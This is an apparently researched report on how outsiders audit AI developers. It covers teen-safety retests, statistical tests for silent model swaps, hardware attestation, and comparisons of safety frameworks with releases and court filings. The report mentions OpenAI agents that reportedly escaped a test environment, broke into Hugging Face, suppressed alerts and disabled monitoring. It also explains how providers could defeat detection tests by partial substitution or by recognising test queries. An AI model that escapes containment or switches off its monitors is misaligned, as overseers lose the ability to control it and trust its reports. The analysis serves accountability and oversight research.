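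Steel and colleagues found that none of the four products verifies age at sign-up and that no company publishes the error rates of its age estimates, which they did not measure either. No dedicated outside test of ChatGPT's parental controls or age prediction appears to have come out since late 2025. CCDH held its conversations from the simulated girl's account before OpenAI introduced age prediction.

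Repeating the same prompts now would be a weak test of the new system, because an adult researcher with a new account does not use ChatGPT as a teenager does. Researchers would need to recruit teenagers, with their parents' consent, whose existing accounts list an adult's birth date. If ChatGPT applied the restrictions to all 60 teenagers in a sample, it could still be missing up to about 5% of such users. The researchers would also need a group of adults, since a system that restricted everyone would also pass the test with teenagers.

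Parental controls are easier to check. A family could send the same prompts from the teenager's account with the controls on and off, and test whether the teenager can get around the controls by opening a second account.

### What a fair retest requires

To avoid OpenAI's first objection, a retest should use the consumer app. It can also test the API to see whether the two differ. Wang and colleagues' method is a good model. They sent each prompt five times, spread the runs over several new accounts, and queried the API and the website within seconds of each other. They also switched off memory, which lets a chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Switching it off makes results easier to compare but less like ordinary use, so some tests should run in real users' accounts.

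Testers must record the date, and the exact model version wherever the product reveals it. The model's name alone is not enough, because Kirgis and colleagues tested a model under the same API name two months apart and found that its behaviour had reversed. Outsiders usually cannot return to an old version of the app, so they need to collect a baseline before they know that a change is coming. This need not be expensive. The McGill team spent about $42 on API fees, although it also had university computers.

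Running the same prompts several times on each version shows whether answers differ more between versions than within one. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) used this approach to study memory by having 160 people ask the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Political slant differed slightly more between answers with and without memory than between two answers without it. A retest on self-harm would also need a wide range of prompts.

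The testers should publish their criteria before they start, with examples of partial answers that pass and partial answers that fail, but keep some prompts private. The judges should receive the old and new answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. In CCDH's test, judges could have guessed the model even with its name removed, because 99% of GPT-5's answers included an invitation to continue, compared with only 9% of GPT-4o's. Testers would have to cut these invitations and judge them separately.

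If the testers keep every answer, they can also resolve some disputes after the old model is no longer available. For example, clinicians could grade the same 240 answers under both CCDH's definition and OpenAI's policy to show how much of the disagreement comes from using different standards.

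## Silent changes of model: statistical tests of what is being served

CCDH could compare GPT-4o with GPT-5 because OpenAI had announced the new model and still offered the old one. Developers can also change which model answers, or how well it runs, without telling anyone. Two such cases became public in September 2025, and in both, users noticed the change before the company explained it.

### What users noticed in September 2025

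On 27 September a ChatGPT user wrote on X that the app was passing some messages to a different model from the one selected. The evidence was telemetry (technical data the app exchanges with OpenAI's servers), which named the model behind each reply. Some replies came from "gpt-5-chat-safety", a model OpenAI had not documented. A day later the pseudonymous Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. The selected model answered when the user asked for a summary of the last reply, but the safety model answered when the user praised the chatbot by its nickname before making the same request.

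OpenAI had announced the plan in general terms. On 2 September, it promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that testing had started. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted that even paying users could not switch the routing off. OpenAI later published a help text, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth* (2025), about a "Used GPT-5" label.

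The telemetry showed whether another model had answered, without any need for statistics. Lex also concluded that the router reacts to any personal or emotional remark, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it comes from one user's chats. OpenAI could also remove the model's name from the telemetry at any time. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a chatbot's answer to that question is generally poor evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a hidden instruction could usually make other companies' models claim to be Meta's Llama.

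Anthropic's case involved faults, not a deliberate change. According to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company began investigating in early September and on 9 September confirmed two faults, the first of which had begun five weeks earlier, on 5 August. It thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate them. A technical account on 17 September reported a third fault.

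The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, reports that this affected about 0.8% of requests for the model at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August, as InfoQ (2025) also reports. On Amazon's cloud platform, which sells access to the same model, the share never exceeded 0.18%, so a tester there would have noticed almost nothing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

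In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic admitted that its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected chats. Anthropic said that it never lowers quality to cope with demand. Outsiders cannot verify that, but stray Thai characters look more like the result of an accident than of an attempt to save money.

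Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a hidden instruction to write briefly. The company had told users about the first change in the product. Each change affected different users at different times, and internal tests again failed to reproduce the problem at first. The API was unaffected, so even a perfect monitor of the API would have missed all three changes.

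### How many queries a simple test needs

Suppose a tester has only a model's answers and wants to know whether the model has changed. The simplest test repeats one question whose answer is either right or wrong. If the model was right with probability p₁ before and p₂ after, the number of queries needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (its power). For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is about 353, so the tester needs that many queries before the change and the same number after it.

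The number of queries needed rises steeply as the change gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 70% to 69% takes about 33,000 queries in each period. The same problem arises when a large change affects only a few requests. If Anthropic's first fault had lowered the rate of right answers from 70% to 60%, but only in the requests it misdirected, the overall rate would have fallen by 1.6 percentage points at the peak, when 16% of requests were misdirected. A tester would then have needed about 13,000 queries in each period. At the start, when 0.8% were misdirected, the tester would have needed about five million.

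A tester who runs a test every day at the 5% level should expect a false alarm about every 20 days, even if nothing changes. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a stricter threshold, which requires either more queries or a more informative measurement than whether each answer is right or wrong.

### Comparing whole texts

One such measurement uses the complete text of each answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) established this approach, a two-sample test of whether two sets of text could have come from the same source. One set comes from a reference, such as the API last month or a copy of the model on the tester's own computer, and the other comes from the API today.

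The test needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. If x and x′ are two texts from the reference and y and y′ two from the API, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

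where E stands for the average over all such pairs. If both piles come from the same model, texts match across the piles as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. Suppose instead that two reference texts match at 6 positions on average, two API texts at 8, and one of each at 5. The result is then 6 + 8 − 10 = 4.

To find out whether an MMD of 4 is more than chance would produce, the tester runs a permutation test. The tester pools all the texts, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give an MMD of 4 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

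In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against several kinds of altered model. These included quantised models, whose numbers the provider has rounded to save memory and money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a version of Llama sold by a particular company. Eleven produced text that differed from that of the model Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection, and the code is public, so others can repeat the test.

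About six months after that paper appeared, Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could defeat the test. If the provider used a quantised model for only 20% of requests, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. The power falls because the MMD squares the average difference between the piles. When a provider substitutes a share ρ of the answers, that difference shrinks to ρ of its full value and the MMD shrinks to ρ², which is only 4% at 20% substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes small shares as the case that matters economically, since the provider saves money and most answers stay the same.

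Honest providers can also fail these tests. They choose settings such as the temperature, which controls how random each choice of token is, and often add their own hidden instructions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that changing these can make a test wrongly indicate a different model. Cai and colleagues found that, even with random sampling switched off as far as possible, the same models never gave exactly the same outputs through commercial services as on the researchers' own computers.

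*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each API answer with the output of a reference model. In the version that *DiFR* (2025) summarises, the tester generates about 100 reference answers to the same prompt and ranks the API's answer among them by probability. If the API is serving the reference model, all ranks should be equally common. *AgentProv* (2026) records which of several software tools a model chooses to use, rather than the text it writes. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models it tried, but *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a provider could alter those choices just by editing the hidden instructions it gives the model.

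### Reading the probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities. These contain far more information than the chosen token, which is a single draw from the distribution.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a very cheap test from this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. The values vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because servers process many users' requests together. So the researchers average each token's value over a number of requests and calculate

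S = (1/m) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later period and m is the number of tokens. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

The comparison of methods used 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some barely different from the original. The detection score in the table is the probability that a test gives an altered model a higher value than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

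| What the test compares | Detection score | Cost of testing hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Whole texts (Gao and colleagues) | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The cheapest test was also the most sensitive. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which adjusts the model slightly using one training example.

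The team then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which largely prevents false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The 37 changes remain unexplained. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

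Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, so this method probably could not have detected Claude's faults that summer.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed this limitation. At the lowest temperature a model should always choose its most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are practically tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The researchers call these prompts border inputs and find them by sending short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than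 one answer.

Afterwards they send each of five border inputs three times and compare the replies with 50 earlier replies to the same prompt. Even if the tie still holds, all three replies to a prompt will be the same a quarter of the time, but the chance that this happens for all five prompts is only (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. On another set of altered models, this test scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 for the same cost and 0.88 for $67.

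In a live trial, the team tested 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that on 29 January the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model twice the size. Two other changes may have had a similar cause. The match with the changelog is good evidence that the method detects real changes, but without the changelog the researchers would have known only that something had changed.

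### A change is not a decline

The best-known report of a silent decline is hard to interpret. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that between March and June GPT-4 had become much worse at identifying prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the original test was prime. A model that called every number prime would therefore score 100%, and one that called every number composite would score zero, although neither could tell the two kinds apart. In their view GPT-4 had mostly switched from calling numbers prime to calling them composite, so the study had measured a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability.

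The objection is right about ability, but the changed behaviour still mattered to anyone whose software relied on the old answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that the study compared openly different versions, so the substitution was not secret.

The newer tests have the opposite weakness of being too sensitive. They react to changes no user would notice, and they cannot distinguish a retrained model from new server software. In the 2024 audits, the distance between two providers' texts was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on a programming test. An alarm is therefore a reason to properly retest whatever behaviour the tester cares about, with prompts prepared in advance.

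When a developer claims to have changed a model, the absence of an alarm can be more informative than an alarm. Suppose a developer announces that it has retrained a model to refuse questions about doses. Almost any retraining should shift the probabilities of the first token, even for an unrelated prompt, so if a sensitive monitor records no shift around the announced date, that suggests the API is still serving the old model. The developer may have put the safeguard in a filter or in the app instead, and the tester could check those next. If the monitor does record a shift, the developer has changed something, but the new model may still give out doses.

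### Changes that never reach the tester

All these methods assume that the tester's requests are handled the same way as everyone else's. ChatGPT's safety router selected a model for each message according to its topic. A monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour would never have triggered it, and neither would the fragments of Wikipedia that Gao and colleagues used. The tester has to guess which topics trigger a switch and include them in the test.

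A company can also change the model for only some users. If it tries out a new model on 1% of accounts, a tester with 20 accounts has an 18% chance that at least one is included, and needs about 300 accounts for a 95% chance. Testers can't detect a change limited to one country from anywhere else. Where a company assigns models by subscription, as the McGill team found in ChatGPT's app, testers need accounts of each type. Most of these tests also require an API that lets the tester set the temperature or see probabilities, and consumer apps generally allow neither.

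A provider that wants to avoid detection can do so even more easily, because hourly requests for a single token look nothing like normal use. It could recognise them and answer from the old model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That may deter large developers, but it is less likely to deter obscure resellers. Providers can also make testing more expensive without meaning to. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for some models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token test there.

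### Attestation: proof from the hardware

Attestation would replace inference from outputs with a signed statement about what is running. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into or alter. The process has four steps:

1. An evaluator tests a model and records its hash, a short code calculated from the weights and software that changes if anyone alters a single digit.
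2. The developer loads the model into the sealed area of its servers.
3. The processor calculates the hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A user's software checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

If the hashes match, the user is talking to the model that the evaluator tested. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the developer can keep them secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose this kind of comparison for treaties between states, though they warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government.

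The protection appears to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second, and users waited 79 milliseconds for the first token instead of 68. But the largest models run on many chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) report in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that, as of April 2025, Nvidia's protection did not yet cover work spread over several chips, although the company had suggested that its next generation would. They propose going further by enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can verify claims about the chip's work. They expect some version to be feasible, but it would need years of development.

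A provider could send each answer with a cryptographic proof that a particular model had produced it, which would remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. This is still far too slow for a chatbot. One system that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe takes several minutes to prove a single result from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Faster methods exist, but they give weaker guarantees.

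All of this depends on the developer, which owns the servers and must switch on the protection and publish the hashes. Users also need to be able to inspect the software around the model, because they can use a hash of unknown software only to confirm that it has not changed. Companies that resell open models have a commercial reason to offer this, because customers can compare them with rivals selling the same model. A developer with its own model has less to gain, unless a regulator or a large customer demands it.

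The attestation would also have to cover the hidden instructions, the router and the filters, as well as the weights. If these remain outside the sealed area, the developer can change any of them without changing the model's hash. Full attestation would have revealed at once that a different model was answering ChatGPT's emotional messages. It would have helped much less with Claude's faults, which came from the servers and software running the correct weights, because a processor will sign the hash of software even if the software is faulty.

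## OpenAI's safety framework: comparing published documents with releases

Even perfect attestation would prove only which model is running, not whether the developer took the precautions it had promised to take before release. Outsiders can sometimes check those precautions from published documents, without prompting the model. Many leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards they will apply at each level of risk, and a system card for each major model, which describes its tests and safeguards. If the framework requires a safeguard that the system card does not report, the developer has either broken its own rule or failed to document its compliance.

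In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, compared OpenAI's published documents with its release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its safety framework required.

### Two readings of one table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework's entry for that level has three parts, shortened here.

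| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities |
| Risk | More and larger cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that gets around OpenAI's own controls |
| Safeguards | Security controls, safeguards against misuse "for external deployment", and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

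Misalignment here means that the model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The Midas Project read the last row literally to mean that a model with High cyber capability needs misalignment safeguards once OpenAI's own staff use it on a large scale. OpenAI replied that the condition in the middle row applies to the last row too, so a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy.

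OpenAI's reading has some logic, since the safeguards exist to reduce the risks in the middle row. But the last row lists conditions, such as "for external deployment", and OpenAI could easily have added autonomy there. Elsewhere, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. If showing that a model lacks autonomy is part of the safeguards, OpenAI can hardly skip the safeguards because the model lacks autonomy.

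Before there was any dispute, an outside reader had reached the same interpretation as the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualifies this with "probably". The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, but the qualification is some evidence that the text was unclear.

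### What the system card shows

OpenAI disclosed most of the facts the accusation relied on. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, so it did not stop harmful actions as they happened, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The two sides therefore disagreed much more about whether OpenAI needed stronger safeguards than about whether it had them.

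Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that proxy tests and internal experts had found no such capability. But OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for that capability.

The other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI took the results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, a scenario counted as solved if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, so the score is weak evidence of reliability. US government testers saw the model make progress on hard problems after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage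 attacks, and in Irregular's other tests it sometimes asked for hints or gave up.

OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model's cyber capability was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It also could not confidently rule out that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, but it proceeded as if the model was not.

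The dispute resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Because these were different models, the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But if the models in the attack could act alone for days, as reports suggested, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards for them on either reading of the table.

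### SB 53

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. California's SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, gave them legal force in January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

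The act bans materially false statements about compliance or catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI's claim that the framework is ambiguous might help it under that exception, but the exception does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required.

A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to a summary by the law firm Metaverse Law. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, compares that with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. For someone with $100,000, a proportional fine would be about 14 cents. A public finding that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt it more than the fine.

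Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties, so the Midas Project could complain but not sue for them. When Nolan asked in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California does not appear to have announced any ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the act, asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026.

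### A late model card and a missed threshold

Some gaps between promises and releases are easier to establish because they depend on a date or a number. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had also promised to be open about how it applied its safety framework.

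Google replied that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But within days, anyone could use the model for free in the Gemini app. Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Both dates were public, so the delay was beyond dispute. Critics said the card was too sparse to show whether the company had kept its commitments, and a fuller version followed on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was meeting them.

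A similar dispute in February 2026 was harder to settle. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, an updated version of Gemini's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run more tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the published documents.

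In its August 2025 framework, Musk's company xAI ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone could see that the score exceeded the limit, so xAI had to defend an exception it had not mentioned in advance.

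### Finding quiet edits

A developer can revise its framework at any time, so a fair comparison uses the version in force when the model was released. Watchdogs save copies of policy pages at regular intervals, or look up dated copies in the Internet Archive, and use software to highlight the differences between versions. An independent archive's copy is especially useful because the developer cannot alter it. The Midas Project publishes the changes it finds on a website called Watchtower.

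The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework came with a change log, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the log was incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out one omission. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to test models it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to see how dangerous they could become. The 2025 version mentions fine-tuning only as something testers might do if OpenAI planned to release the model's weights. The change log describes the revision of this part as providing "more detail".

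Under the new version, testers are still supposed to use a model that almost never refuses, which serves part of the same purpose. Comparing the two versions shows that OpenAI narrowed a promise, but not why it did so or whether its tests became weaker. SB 53 should make unexplained edits rarer in the frameworks that developers publish to comply with the act, but developers can still quietly change their voluntary policies.

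### What published documents leave out

Comparing documents requires few resources and no permission from the developer. Readers can check the result themselves because the evidence is the company's own words. Of the methods used in these cases, it is the easiest way to establish that a document is missing, a deadline has passed or two statements conflict.

But the comparison only tests what the developer chooses to write. If OpenAI had stated that adequate misalignment safeguards were in place, the Midas Project would have found no gap. Checking whether the statement was true would have required non-public evidence of the kind outside reviewers saw for Anthropic's risk report.

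A safeguard can also exist and still fail. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Readers would not have learned from an accurate description of the monitoring system that an agent could switch it off.

Watchdogs can most easily catch developers that make precise promises and disclose awkward facts, which gives every developer a reason to write vaguely. xAI's 50% limit was easy to check, but a promise of "appropriate safeguards" would have been as hard to refute as Google's promise to delete records of visits to abortion clinics. After the attack on Hugging Face, several experts argued that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level, at which the company had promised to "halt further development"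 until it had specified adequate safeguards. One definition of that level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the models had probably qualified, but admitted that the phrase was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about it.

Legal penalties may strengthen the incentive. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it, which was much thinner than its voluntary policy and attached no binding measures to its risk levels. An auditor might find that Anthropic had followed this framework perfectly and still learn little about the company's safety. Minimum standards for frameworks' contents would help, but the writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength because the technology is changing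 too fast for legislators to prescribe the details.

Strict rules can also distort a developer's judgement of its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Outsiders cannot tell from a published conclusion how much such pressure influenced it.

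### California's lawsuit

A court case can make internal documents public. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Watchdogs could not have checked the second allegation against policies that OpenAI never published.

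The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers misleading business practices more generally, so the state can challenge OpenAI's public assurances about testing without first establishing what the *Preparedness Framework* required.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 cases of losing control of agents during testing, although it had admitted to investigators that there were more than 80. The two totals may use different definitions of an incident, but outsiders could not have learned the larger one by comparing OpenAI's publications.

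A subpoena may not produce full answers. The state served one on OpenAI on 30 September and complains that the company has responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that it was being singled out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

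If the case goes ahead, the state can demand relevant documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can order OpenAI to comply. Emails or monitoring logs could show what staff knew about a safeguard when the company described it to the public, as internal emails did in the Volkswagen case. Evidence used at trial usually becomes public. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to reconsider an earlier agreement with OpenAI, citing new evidence from Musk's lawsuit against the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The coalition was already critical of OpenAI, but its letter shows how outsiders can use documents from a case they did not bring.

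This route is slow, and a judge may keep trade secrets and security details confidential. OpenAI could also settle without admitting anything, as Meta did over its housing advertisements, and most of the documents might then never become public.

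## Anthropic's risk report: what reviewers with inside access can add

A court case brings out internal documents only after something has gone wrong, but a developer can invite reviewers in while it is still making its decisions. Outsiders need an invitation, a leak or a subpoena to check practices that never show in a public product, such as how a company monitors the models its own staff use or how it decides that a model is safe enough for staff to use.

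Since 2025, Anthropic has invited several such reviews from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The most useful one to follow concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic published a redacted version in August and kept a fuller one for internal use. In the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February.

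### What METR accepted and what it did not

The section contains eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. Further claims are that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model.

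These claims can partly substitute for one another. If the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low even if the tests for misalignment are poor. A reviewer can therefore agree that the risk is low and still reject much of the argument for it.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a "relatively lightweight" review based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. That reason becomes weaker as Anthropic builds more capable models.

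They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is a serious objection to any reassuring result. Suppose a reader is initially 90% sure that the risk is low, and the methods produce a "low" result 95% of the time when this is true. If they also produce that result 60% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the reader's doubt only from 10% to about 7%. If they did so only 5% of the time, the doubt would fall to about 0.6%.

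Anthropic concedes part of this. It lists as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find.

### Examples the public did not see

The report describes automated systems that review records of internal use afterwards, and others that block certain actions as they happen. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and her colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

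A clean record is stronger evidence that no serious incidents occurred when the monitoring is more likely to catch them. If the monitoring catches a share c of serious incidents, the chance that it misses all of k independent ones is (1 − c)ᵏ. It would miss all of three incidents about once in a thousand times if c is 90%, and about a third of the time if c is 30%. An example that lowers a reviewer's estimate of c therefore also makes every month without an alarm weaker evidence. Readers of the review know in which direction the withheld examples shift that estimate, but they cannot judge by how much.

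Another section of the same report shows a similar gap between the public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI in its own research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

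The public sentence fairly summarized the central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect that the models had crossed it.

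### Six days at OpenAI

METR also investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. This time the reviewers examined what had happened rather than a company's argument about what might happen. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

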